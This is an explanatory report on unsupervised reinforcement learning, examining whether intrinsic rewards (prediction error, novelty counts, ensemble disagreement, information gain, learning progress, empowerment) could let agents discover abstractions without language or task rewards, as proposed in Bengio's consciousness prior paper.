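# Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Rewards as a Test of Whether Agents Discover Abstractions Without Language

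## The proposal: test the objective with language and task rewards removed

Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error without giving it a task. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and earns reward from a formula applied to its own experience. It might earn more for reaching a place it has rarely visited, or for encountering events it failed to predict. Researchers mostly use this training to prepare agents for later tasks. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, proposed using it to test whether a training objective (the quantity that training increases or decreases) leads agents to discover abstractions without language. If an agent has never received a sentence or a goal, and its internal variables come to track things like "object", "support" and "about to fall",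 the objective is the most likely source of those concepts, because neither a teacher's words nor a task reward supplied them. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, and the proposal takes up a few sentences near its end.

### Agents, rewards and representations

Reinforcement learning (RL) runs as a loop. The agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and picks an action using its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The environment then returns a new observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, gives the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

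V_π(s_0) = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, R is the reward for taking a_t in s_t, π is the policy, and E is the average over all random outcomes.

The formula doesn't specify the reward R. Usually a designer chooses it with a goal in mind, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing otherwise. This is called an extrinsic reward, or task reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, with no task specified. One of the simplest that Murphy describes is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited situation s, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In unsupervised RL, the agent trains only on intrinsic reward. Researchers may still use task rewards afterwards to measure what the agent learned.

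An observation can be an image of many thousands of pixels, few of which matter individually. The network's encoder turns the observation into a representation, the internal variables that the network computes. The underlying properties that can change, such as an object's position or mass, are called factors of variation. A representation is disentangled when an experimenter can read off each factor separately. An abstraction keeps what matters for prediction or control across many situations and drops the rest. For example, "unstable" is an abstraction when applied to a tower of blocks, because it covers wooden and plastic towers, tall and short, and helps predict what will happen next while ignoring colour. A learned behaviour can also be an abstraction if it works across many situations.

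Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there before acting.

A world model can predict well and still miss what matters. Murphy gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict images. The background fills most of the picture and is easy to predict, so the model may use its capacity there and neglect a small moving object that control depends on. Researchers call this objective mismatch. A common remedy is to train the representation on reward as well, so that it distinguishes situations of different value and can merge those of equal value. This works because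 the task reward already specifies what matters. To test whether an agent can discover this for itself, an experimenter has to remove the task reward.

### The consciousness prior

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption the learner starts with that favors some solutions over others. Bengio's consciousness prior is the assumption that useful high-level knowledge consists of statements linking only a few variables. "Conscious" here means attended to and available for report. It does not imply that the agent feels anything, and Bengio's paper expressly leaves out the self and subjective perception. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review, names two sources for the idea. One is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's division of thought into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The other is Global Workspace Theory, a neuroscience theory in which attention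 selects a few pieces of information and broadcasts them to the rest of the brain.

Bengio turns this picture into a design with two levels:

h_t = F(x_t, h_{t−1})

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, m_{t−1}, z_t)

The encoder F takes the current observation x_t and the previous state and produces h_t, a very large representation of everything the agent might attend to. An attention mechanism C then selects a few elements of h_t to form c_t, the attended or "conscious" state. The selection depends on the previous attended state, a memory m and random noise z. The noise varies which elements are selected, which helps the agent try out several plans or interpretations. In a kitchen, h_t might cover the position of every utensil, the light and the sounds from the street, while c_t holds little more than "kettle", "on" and "will boil". The agent can store c_t in memory, and a separate verifier network can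 later score how well the stored statement fits the new h_t.

The assumption about knowledge itself takes the form of a sparse factor graph. A factor graph writes the joint probability of many variables as a product of smaller functions, each of which takes in only some of the variables:

P(V_1, …, V_n) = f_1(S_1) × f_2(S_2) × … / Z

Each S_j is a subset of the variables, each factor f_j scores how well the values in its subset go together, and Z rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. The graph is sparse when every subset is small. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables needs over a million entries, whereas 30 factors of three variables each need 240 in total. Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, meaning that some of the variables nearly determine the others. In an energy function, where low energy means high probability, such a factor makes a "strong dip".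 Variables in a sparse graph can still depend on each other, as with "knife" and "fork", which are separate concepts that often appear together.

Bengio's evidence that the world has this form comes largely from language. A sentence can be true and worth stating with only a few words, and the facts and rules of classical AI are much the same. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, a later and longer restatement, add that relations in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) often join just two things. They limit the claim to knowledge that people can put into words; other knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, may not have this structure. This is awkward for the experiment, because a designer who builds the small attended state into an agent is drawing on the structure of human sentences, even if the agent never receives one.

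Bengio also warns against using the paper's most obvious training objective to train attention. Under this objective, the agent attends to some present elements B, predicts some future elements A, and learns to make log P(A|B) as large as possible. Bengio accepts this for training the predictor and the encoder. But if it also trained the attention that chooses A and B, the learner would always choose a pair in which A follows trivially from B. An agent could attend to the colour of a wall, predict that the wall will have the same colour a moment later, and get a perfect score every time. The paper leaves the right objective for attention as an open question. Bengio mentions mutual information, entropy or diversity as possible ingredients, to spread attention over many variables, and expects that the agent's actual RL reward could ultimately serve as the objective.

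That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the experiment the paper then proposes, in which the agent gets no task reward. The intrinsic reward has to direct the agent's attention toward things worth knowing. The paper gives no formula for this reward and specifies only that it should favour discovering how the environment works.

### Why language and task reward have to go

Bengio concedes that natural language input would probably help an agent learn better and more abstract representations. A sentence refers to a handful of concepts, so having to translate its attended state into sentences and back would push an agent's internal variables to match the things that people have words for. Bengio calls this a weak form of supervision. The lecture abstract *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition* describes language as an extra hint about the abstractions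 that humans have already discovered.

Help from language makes it hard to tell what produced an abstraction. Suppose an agent often hears "the tower is unstable" and later turns out to have an internal variable for instability. Either the objective or the sentences may have produced that variable, and the finished agent will look the same in both cases. Bengio therefore wants the early experiments to run without linguistic input, so that any success can be attributed to the "training objective and the training framework alone".

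The same reasoning applies to task reward. If a designer gives an agent a point whenever a tower stays up, the agent learns from the designer that the difference between standing and falling matters. A single number per step carries less information than a sentence, but it still reflects a person's choice about what matters. Bengio says the consciousness prior could also be used in ordinary supervised learning or in RL with tasks, but recommends unsupervised RL for testing whether it can discover abstractions on its own.

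The paper cites babies as evidence that learning is possible under such conditions, because they pick up some intuitive physics without verbal guidance. Goyal and Bengio similarly think the abilities of System 2 probably existed before language, since some birds of the crow family reason surprisingly well on the spot. These examples show that a learner can do without words, but they are weaker evidence that a network with random initial weights could learn this way, because it lacks a baby's evolved brain and body.

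The proposal also assumes that the learner should be able to act. Showing a network a great deal of silent video would also remove language and rewards, but Goyal and Bengio doubt that watching would be enough, because a learner may need to act on its environment to discover what causes what. For example, a barometer's needle drops before rain, so a pure observer could conclude that the needle causes the rain. Pushing the needle down by hand would show that it doesn't. In his lecture, Bengio argues for moving from fixed datasets to unsupervised RL because an agent can act to acquire information. He also pairs the consciousness prior with a second assumption, that good concepts often correspond to things an agent can change one at a time.

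Part of the case against removing tasks entirely comes from the same author. In another lecture abstract, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, he expects the demands of reasoning, planning and dealing with causes to push a learner toward the concepts that humans manipulate with language. An agent without a task faces few such demands unless its intrinsic reward creates them. Removing tasks therefore makes the experiment cleaner but may also make it harder for the prior to pass.

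As a last, practical premise, Bengio recommends toy experiments that run quickly, because the theory could develop in many directions. In a toy world, the experimenters also know beforehand which concepts a good representation should separate, so they can easily check the result. They must know these concepts to look for them, but they must not give them to the agent.

The 2017 version of the paper says it "would be better" to start without linguistic input, and the December 2019 revision changes this to "might be better". Both versions are still online, so quotations of the sentence differ. The revision keeps the rest of the argument but drops a paragraph on baselines and an oracle upper bound. A baseline is a simpler system that a new method ought to beat, and an oracle is a system given the right answer, whose score shows how much room a method has to improve. The softer verb changes little,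 but the missing paragraph matters more, because without it the proposal has almost nothing on how to tell whether the experiment succeeded.

### The block pile in numbers

Bengio illustrates a good abstraction with a pile of blocks about to topple. It is often easy to predict whether the pile will end up on or off the table, but very hard, even for people, to predict where each block will come to rest. Predicting the future pixel by pixel is close to hopeless.

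The paper gives no figures, but some simple ones make the contrast plain. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Divide the table and the floor around it into 100 cells and let ten blocks fall. If each block could land in any cell with equal chance, independently of the others, the uncertainty is

10 × log2(100) ≈ 66 bits.

That is the upper limit; blocks that bounce off each other or tend to land close by would bring it down. Now ask only whether the pile goes off the table, and suppose that the agent can look at the pile and give 95% to "yes". The remaining uncertainty is

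−0.95 × log2(0.95) − 0.05 × log2(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

The abstraction discards nearly all other information. If 80 of the 100 cells are on the floor, even knowing that all ten blocks are off the table leaves up to 63 bits of uncertainty about where they are.

Low uncertainty cannot be the only criterion. "The table will still be there" carries practically zero bits of uncertainty, so it beats "the pile falls" on that measure, just as a prediction of the wall colour would. Counting how much uncertainty a prediction removes would fix this, but it can still favour detailed predictions over the abstraction. If half of all piles go off the table, the agent faces 1 bit of uncertainty before looking and 0.29 bits afterwards, a gain of 0.71 bits, while the forecast about the table gains nothing. But an agent that learns to narrow each block's landing place from 100 cells to 50 gains one bit per block,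 or ten in all, which is about fourteen times the gain from the abstraction. Restricting attention to one variable at a time does not solve the problem, since a single block's landing place still yields 1 bit against 0.71.

Bengio attaches a condition to the example that favours the abstraction, which is that the predictable aspect should also have a big impact on what comes next or on the right decision now. Whether the pile falls determines whether there will be a noise, whether anything breaks and whether the tower needs rebuilding, but it hardly matters whether the red block lies in cell 41 or cell 42. An intrinsic reward suited to the experiment would have to be sensitive to consequences of this kind without anyone telling the agent which ones matter.

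### What a pass would require

The revised paper does not define success for the test, but its argument implies three conditions. The agent would have to form abstractions that its designer did not supply, a comparison agent without the objective would have to lack them, and the abstractions would have to be useful in situations the agent had not encountered during training.

Designers can supply abstractions in many ways besides words and rewards. If the agent in the block world receives a list of block positions instead of an image, the designer has already given it the concept "block". If it has a built-in "stack" action, it doesn't have to learn that skill. An encoder pretrained on labelled photographs gives it information from the labels indirectly. The fewer abstractions designers supply, the better the test shows whether the agent can discover them itself.

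Checking for an abstraction also requires a person to choose which property to look for. Experimenters normally use a probe, a simple model that they fit to the representation to see whether it contains that property. A probe for "about to fall" can find only that property, so a concept that the agent has and people lack would go unnoticed. The probe must also stay simple, because a powerful enough probe could predict a fall from a representation that merely stored the camera image, even though the agent had abstracted nothing. Bengio's own standard for a good representation includes this limit, since it says that a simple transformation of h_t should be enough to pick out a single factor.

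The comparison agent is necessary because networks can look meaningful without having learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a probe finds "about to fall" in the trained agent, the experimenters should try the same probe on a copy with random weights. They also need a copy trained for equally long on the results of random actions. An intrinsic reward changes which observations the agent seeks out, and only a comparison with this second copy can show whether that made a difference.

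Bengio later co-authored a study with a good example of such a control. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent that plans ahead using the small attended state with a nearly identical agent without this restriction. The agents had to cross an 8 by 8 grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The restricted agent could attend to only eight of the 64 cells when predicting the result of an action. The two agents did about equally well on grids like those in training, but the restricted agent did clearly better, over 20 independent runs, on grids turned by 90 degrees with more or less lava than before.

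The result supports the idea that a small attended state helps an agent cope with new layouts. It does not answer the 2017 question, because the agents trained on a task reward, a point for reaching the goal, and the environment presented each grid cell as a ready-made object. One variant came closer to the proposal by learning its representation from a million random moves, before any reward counted, and then keeping it fixed. It learned the task late and performed worse on familiar grids, presumably because the reward could no longer reshape the representation, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. But this variant explored at random, without an intrinsic reward, so it did not test the proposal either.

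Bengio names two measures of usefulness in new situations: how little experience an agent needs to learn something, and how well it performs when conditions differ from those of training. Goyal and Bengio explain that the second measure is needed because a network can fit the peculiarities of its training data, and testing it on examples from the same source will never reveal this. For the block pile, new conditions could mean taller towers, odd shapes or a tilted table.

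Current work often tests only whether what an agent learns is useful. Keller and colleagues train world models under 24 intrinsic rewards and, as the proposal requires, keep the task reward from influencing the model or the exploration. They then score each model by how well it supports tasks. A good score shows that the agent learned something reusable, but not what it learned. One of the test worlds also provides gathering and crafting as ready-made actions, so the agent doesn't have to discover them.

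A failure would be harder to interpret than a pass. The agent might lack the concept "about to fall" because the objective was wrong, because the network was too small, or because it never knocked over a tower while exploring. An oracle test would help here, in which the same agent gets the true variables from the start and is tested on new towers. If it also does badly, then discovering concepts was not its only problem, and the experiment has not yet tested the objective.

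## How intrinsic rewards pay an agent for learning about its world

Bengio did not specify a formula for the intrinsic reward, but several candidates already existed. Some measure how wrong the agent's predictions are or how unfamiliar its surroundings look. Others measure how much several models' predictions differ, how quickly predictions improve, or how much control the agent has. Different formulas can lead the same agent to different places, so the choice of formula largely determines what the agent has a chance to learn.

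A reward is intrinsic only if it does not depend on a designer's understanding of what the agent sees. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, take this condition from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who consider an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information across stimuli, whatever the stimuli mean. A bonus for watching something the agent failed to predict meets this condition, but a bonus for watching a tower fall does not, because somebody had to know what a tower is.

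A small example shows how the candidate intrinsic rewards differ. An agent with a world model can visit three places, and its prediction error is the mean squared difference between its predicted and actual observations.

- In a corridor that it has mastered, the error is 0.01.
- At a toy with buttons, the error was 1.0 at first and has fallen to 0.5 with practice.
- In front of a television showing random noise, the error is 2.0 and will stay there, because nothing in one picture helps to predict the next.

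An agent that wanted to know how this world works would spend its time on the toy.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest candidate uses the error itself as the reward:

r_t = ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

Here f is the world model and s_{t+1} is the state that actually followed. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the idea to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The idea is appealing because errors tend to be large where the agent has little experience and to shrink as it learns, so the agent should move on by itself once it can predict a place well.

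In the example, the agent gets a reward of 0.01 from the corridor, 0.5 from the toy and 2.0 from the television. It plays with the toy until it finds the television, which it then never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the problem exactly. They measure error as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. For an ideal predictor, they prove that

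expected surprisal = information gained about the world's rules + entropy of the noise

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random outcome. Bengio's test depends on the information term, which falls to zero as the agent learns. The noise term remains, and it makes up the whole reward when the agent is in front of the television.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only a shortage of data makes the error a good guide to where to explore. A television can therefore distract the agent even when what it shows is not random. A grandmaster's chess game follows strict rules, but a small network may predict it no better than static.

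Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to remove the noise before measuring the error. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of each leaf, and it has no need to. They therefore trained an encoder φ on an inverse dynamics task: given the representations of two successive observations, guess which action the agent took in between. Leaves give no clue about the action, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. The reward is then the error in predicting the representation:

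r_t = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where φ̂ is the predicted representation and η sets the scale. If the television plays regardless of what the agent does, the encoder can drop the picture, and the reward for watching it falls from 2.0 to about zero. Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a 3D maze game, by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent still learned to reach its goal every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. Both agents also received a task reward for reaching the goal.

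An agent loses much of this protection when it can control what a television shows. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a maze and added an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Learning probably slowed because a new picture reveals that the agent changed the channel, and an encoder trained to guess actions will keep that information.

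### Novelty

A novelty reward depends on how unfamiliar a situation is, regardless of how well the agent predicts what will happen next. The standard form is the visit-count bonus 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. If the agent has been in the corridor 10,000 times and at the toy and the television 100 times each, the bonus is 0.01 in the corridor and 0.1 at either the toy or the television.

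The agent's reward for watching the television depends on what it counts. If it counts visits to places, it receives 0.1, the same as for the toy. If it counts images, it receives 1 each time because every noise picture is new. Pathak and colleagues point out that noise is a problem for counting just as it is for prediction. Counting places avoids this problem, but only because someone has already defined what a place is for the agent.

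Exact counts are also of little use in worlds made of images, where almost no observation occurs twice. The method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* replaces them with two networks. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations that the agent has collected:

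r_t = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor gets them right only for images like those it trained on, so its error works like a soft count of the similar images it has seen. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones.

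In this design, the same picture always produces the same target numbers, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome. But each noise picture is still a new input, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching the television until the predictor has learned how f responds to static in general, which can take a long time. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the design by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

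Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a practical problem with novelty rewards. Programs often rescale the novelty scores within each batch of episodes, so some episode always ranks as the most novel, even as the episodes grow more alike and the agent explores less and less of its world.

A more basic weakness of novelty, for Bengio's purpose, is that neither formula includes an action or its consequence. An agent could visit every room of a building and collect all the novelty reward without learning what the light switches do.

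### Disagreement and information gain

Another approach trains several world models on the agent's experience and pays for situations where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, define the reward as the variance across the ensemble:

r_t = Var_i[ f_i(s_t, a_t) ]

In the corridor, all the models have learned the same thing, so the variance is close to zero. At the half-learned toy, three models might predict that a button will move a lever by 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.17. In front of the television, each model does best by predicting the average picture, a flat grey, so the models eventually agree and the variance falls, even though their predictions are always wrong.

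The models take a while to agree. Suppose each one estimates the average brightness of a pixel from its own sample of n noise pictures. If the noise has a variance of 2.0, the estimates will have a variance of 2.0/n. After ten pictures that is 0.2, slightly more than the reward for the toy, and after a thousand it is 0.002. The television therefore attracts the agent at first, but the attraction fades as the models see more pictures.

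*Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes disagreement as a Bayesian measure of the model's uncertainty. The fully Bayesian version is information gain. The agent holds a probability for every possible set of rules θ that its world might follow, and the reward measures how far a new observation shifts those probabilities:

r_t = KL[ p(θ | old data and new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data) ]

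KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the agent thinks the left and right buttons are equally likely to open the toy's lid, one press shows which one does, and the agent earns 1 bit. Once the agent knows that the television is random, another noise picture doesn't change its beliefs, so the agent earns 0.

This candidate comes closest to rewarding the agent for discovering how its environment works, but it is also the hardest to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the agent needs an explicit list of possible worlds and has to update its belief in each of them after every step, which is usually intractable.

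Information gain can also reward an agent for learning about the present state of the world instead of its rules. In Belikov's example, an agent throws a fair die. It gains ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats (2.58 bits) each time it sees which face came up, even if it already knows how dice behave, so it could keep earning this reward by throwing the die forever. An experiment in Bengio's spirit therefore has to measure the information gained about rules.

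### Learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for noise in 1991 as well, and Oudeyer and Kaplan later developed it. The agent earns the improvement in its predictions instead of the error:

r_t = error before learning from the observation − error afterwards

The agent receives a reward of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the toy. It receives none for the corridor, where it has nothing left to improve, and none for the television, where it cannot improve. Once the agent has mastered the toy, that reward also falls to zero, and the agent has to look for something else it can learn. In principle, this produces a curriculum without a teacher.

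In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) propose a method that needs fairly little computation. Alongside the world model, they train a small error model to estimate how large an error the world model's previous version would have made in a given situation. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. They tested the method on handwritten digits, where an image of 0 always led to the same image and an image of 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both had fallen to zero after about 150 steps.

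Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the old error to the new one. Halving the error at the toy from 1.0 to 0.5 gives a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and so does halving the error in the corridor from 0.01 to 0.005. An agent with this reward could therefore spend a lot of time refining its predictions of the corridor, even though they are already accurate.

Hou and colleagues compared several rewards in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. They gave the agents an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, which worked like a television with a remote control. The figures are the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

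| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress did best in the noisy version, though its lead over disagreement was smaller than the spread between its own runs. In the quiet version, disagreement led to more exploration. With noise, exploration fell sharply when the reward was prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, as one would expect when the agent causes the noise itself. The test provides little evidence about abstraction, because the agents were given the car's position and velocity as numbers and didn't have to learn them. It also wasn't task-free, since each run contained three reward points at random locations.

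Learning progress is also only an approximation of information gain. Hou and colleagues prove, assuming simple Gaussian noise, that their reward never falls below a fixed multiple of the information gained. Elmoznino and colleagues find a similar lower limit for the classic formula in a restricted class of environments. Neither result rules out a reward that is too high. For example, a network that memorises the last noise picture will predict that picture better and appear to have made progress.

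### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what follows:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and H is entropy. A is the action, S′ is the situation that follows, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a. Empowerment is higher in situations that can lead to many different outcomes, and lower when the outcome remains uncertain after the agent has chosen an action. In a corridor, an agent that can go forwards or backwards has 1 bit of empowerment. A toy with four buttons, each with its own reliable effect, gives 2 bits. The television gives 0 because the agent's actions don't affect its pictures.

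So the agent goes to the toy, but for a different reason than under learning progress. Empowerment does not depend on the errors of 0.01, 0.5 and 2.0. A toy the agent mastered long ago still gives 2 bits every time, so the agent has no reason to stop playing with it. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to a person hooked on a video game. Empowerment rewards control, which may require learning at first but does not require the agent to keep learning.

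The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Belikov describes a world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and only then learns whether the choices differed. Each action on its own has no visible effect, so one-step empowerment is zero throughout, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

Designers can also shape empowerment by how they define a situation. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, warn that an agent may specialise in the quirks of the description it receives. If that description includes the toy's lid but not the toy's location, the agent gets no reward for carrying the toy around.

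This report describes two rewards related to empowerment later, alongside the experiments that use them. One rewards an agent for skills that lead to recognisably different situations, and the other, a selectivity reward, for changing one factor while leaving the rest alone.

With all the formulas in place, the three locations compare as follows. The units differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

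| Reward | Corridor | Toy | Television | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in pixels | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Television, for good |
| Visit counts, by place | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Toy or television |
| Visit counts, by image | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | Television, for good |
| Disagreement, after 1,000 noise pictures | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.002 | Toy, until the models agree |
| Information gain about rules, in bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | Toy, until it knows the rules |
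| Learning progress | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Toy, until progress stops |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 2 | 0 | Toy, for good |

### The features decide what counts as surprising

Measuring curiosity in a learned feature space makes the experiment circular. It is supposed to show whether a reward can lead an agent to discover what matters, but the reward depends on features that already separate what matters from what doesn't.

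Suppose a tower starts to lean and its tilt changes from 0 to 1, while the agent's hand stays still. The world model predicted no change. If the features are hand position and tilt, the squared error is 0² + 1² = 1, and the agent earns a reward. If the only feature is hand position, the error is 0. The agent then has no reason to spend time near unstable towers, so it will collect little experience from which to learn about them.

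Pathak and colleagues want the features to capture what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, while ignoring everything else, such as leaves. This goal is reasonable, but it is also a theory of relevance that people have worked out in advance. Training on inverse dynamics achieves only part of this goal, because an approaching car matters a great deal to the agent but may reveal nothing about which action the agent just took.

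In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues judge feature spaces by whether they are compact, sufficient and stable. Sufficient means that the features contain all the important information, and the circle reappears in the word "important". None of the four options they examine clearly has all three properties:

- Raw pixels lose nothing and never change, but there are far too many of them, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error.
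- A random network that never learns is stable, but it may lose something important.
- A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, keeps most of the information. It may keep the noise too, and its features shift during training.
- Inverse-dynamics features are compact, but they also shift, and they may omit whatever the agent cannot immediately affect.

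*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) still describes inverse dynamics as the best available way to keep what is essential to the agent. But the MountainCar figures show that it can fail badly when the agent controls the source of the noise.

Learning the features during exploration partly eases the circular dependence between the two. Crude features lead the agent to new experiences, which improve the features, and the improved features expose new surprises. However, the reward is unstable because the features that define it keep changing. Training the features beforehand would avoid this, but the training data would come only from near the starting point, because an agent acting at random stays there.

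This circularity changes what a success would show, though the experiment is still worthwhile. If an agent with inverse-dynamics features discovered "about to fall", it would be partly because the designer built in the assumption that the things worth representing are those the agent can influence. Bengio makes a similar assumption.

### Two routes to an abstraction

What Bengio calls the training objective includes both the intrinsic reward and the training loss. The reward changes the agent's behaviour and so determines which data it gathers, while the loss determines what the encoder keeps from those data. A curious agent may watch a hundred towers collapse while its encoder learns only to track the agent's hand, and even an encoder with a well-designed loss will learn nothing about collapse if the agent never touches a tower.

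The agent of Pathak and colleagues shows both at work. Its training minimises a single expression:

−λ × (expected total reward) + (1 − β) × L_inverse + β × L_forward

L_inverse is the error in predicting the action, L_forward is the error in predicting the next representation, and λ and β are weights. Training the forward model reduces L_forward. The policy's reward is that same error, so as familiar situations become predictable, the agent moves on to ones the model still predicts poorly.

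The agent also has two separate encoders, one in the curiosity module and one in the policy. The curiosity module's encoder learns mainly by guessing actions, while the reward directly shapes the representation in the policy's encoder, because the policy network learns by maximising that reward. A probe might find "about to fall" in one encoder but not the other, so experimenters need to say which one they examined. Zhou and colleagues argue that under any intrinsic reward, representations develop only as far as they help the agent earn more of it. Their position paper reports no experiments, and the argument fits the policy's encoder much better than an encoder with its own loss.

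Some well-known curiosity experiments do not use a loss to update the features while the agent explores. When the features come from a frozen random network, that network cannot acquire an abstraction however well the agent explores. The comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration* also computes disagreement on fixed features. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) trains an autoencoder in advance and then freezes it, and contrasts this with earlier work in which curiosity supplied new images to an autoencoder that was still learning. Exploration could have improved the features only in that earlier work.

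The distinction is essential to Bengio's proposal because the consciousness prior acts through the loss and the intrinsic reward acts through the data. An experimenter can test the prior by training encoders with and without it on the same recorded experience, and test the reward by keeping the loss fixed and comparing experience gathered by curiosity with experience gathered by random actions. Running all four combinations would also show whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, the prior might help only when the agent has watched enough towers fall.

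### Open problems in 2026

Two papers from 2026 show how far the search for a good reward has come. The study by Elmoznino and colleagues asks whether in-context learning could make learning progress cheap to compute. An in-context learner is a sequence model that adapts its predictions to a record of recent events without changing its weights, much as a chatbot adapts to examples in a prompt. To find out what an observation was worth, one can hide it from the record and check how much worse the later predictions become:

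r_t = sum over later steps t′ of [ log ρ(s_t′ | full record) − log ρ(s_t′ | record without s_t) ]

Here ρ is the probability that the model assigns to what happened. Hiding a picture of television noise doesn't affect the model's predictions, so the agent gets no reward for it. Hiding the first press of a button on the toy makes later presses harder to predict, so that press is rewarded. This formula fits Bengio's condition that a good abstraction should have a big impact on what comes next more closely than the older formulas do.

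The main theoretical result, from Elmoznino and colleagues, is a proof that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment. One reason is that an observation gives information about the current situation as well as the environment's rules. Seeing the red block in cell 41 helps the agent predict that the block will still be there a moment later, but teaches the agent nothing about how blocks behave.

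This difficulty disappears if each outcome depends only on the action and the hidden rules, as in a series of independent laboratory trials. The new reward then approaches information gain as the record gets longer. But a pile of blocks doesn't meet this condition, because the effect of adding a block depends on the blocks already there.

The experiments cover only the easier class. The agents had to estimate an unknown function from measurements, break a secret code in the game Mastermind, or work out how potions transform stones. In Mastermind without noise, agents rewarded for surprisal did as well as agents trained on the task itself. When the worlds contained noise, agents rewarded for surprisal did worse than agents acting at random in all three tasks, while agents given either of the two rewards based on learning progress still did well.

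These curious agents received no language and no task reward, but they had other help. Their inputs were codes, stone types or coordinates instead of images, and their predictor had already trained on random play in worlds of the same family. The experimenters then froze the predictor, so exploration could not teach it new concepts. The study therefore tests only whether an intrinsic reward can lead an agent to collect more informative data.

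Belikov proposes a research agenda but reports no results. The agenda describes a predator-and-prey world with both a controllable toy and a noisy television, so that researchers could measure how much time agents waste on each. Every action would use energy. A hungry agent would move more weakly and less reliably, which would lower its empowerment and give it a reason to leave the toy and look for food.

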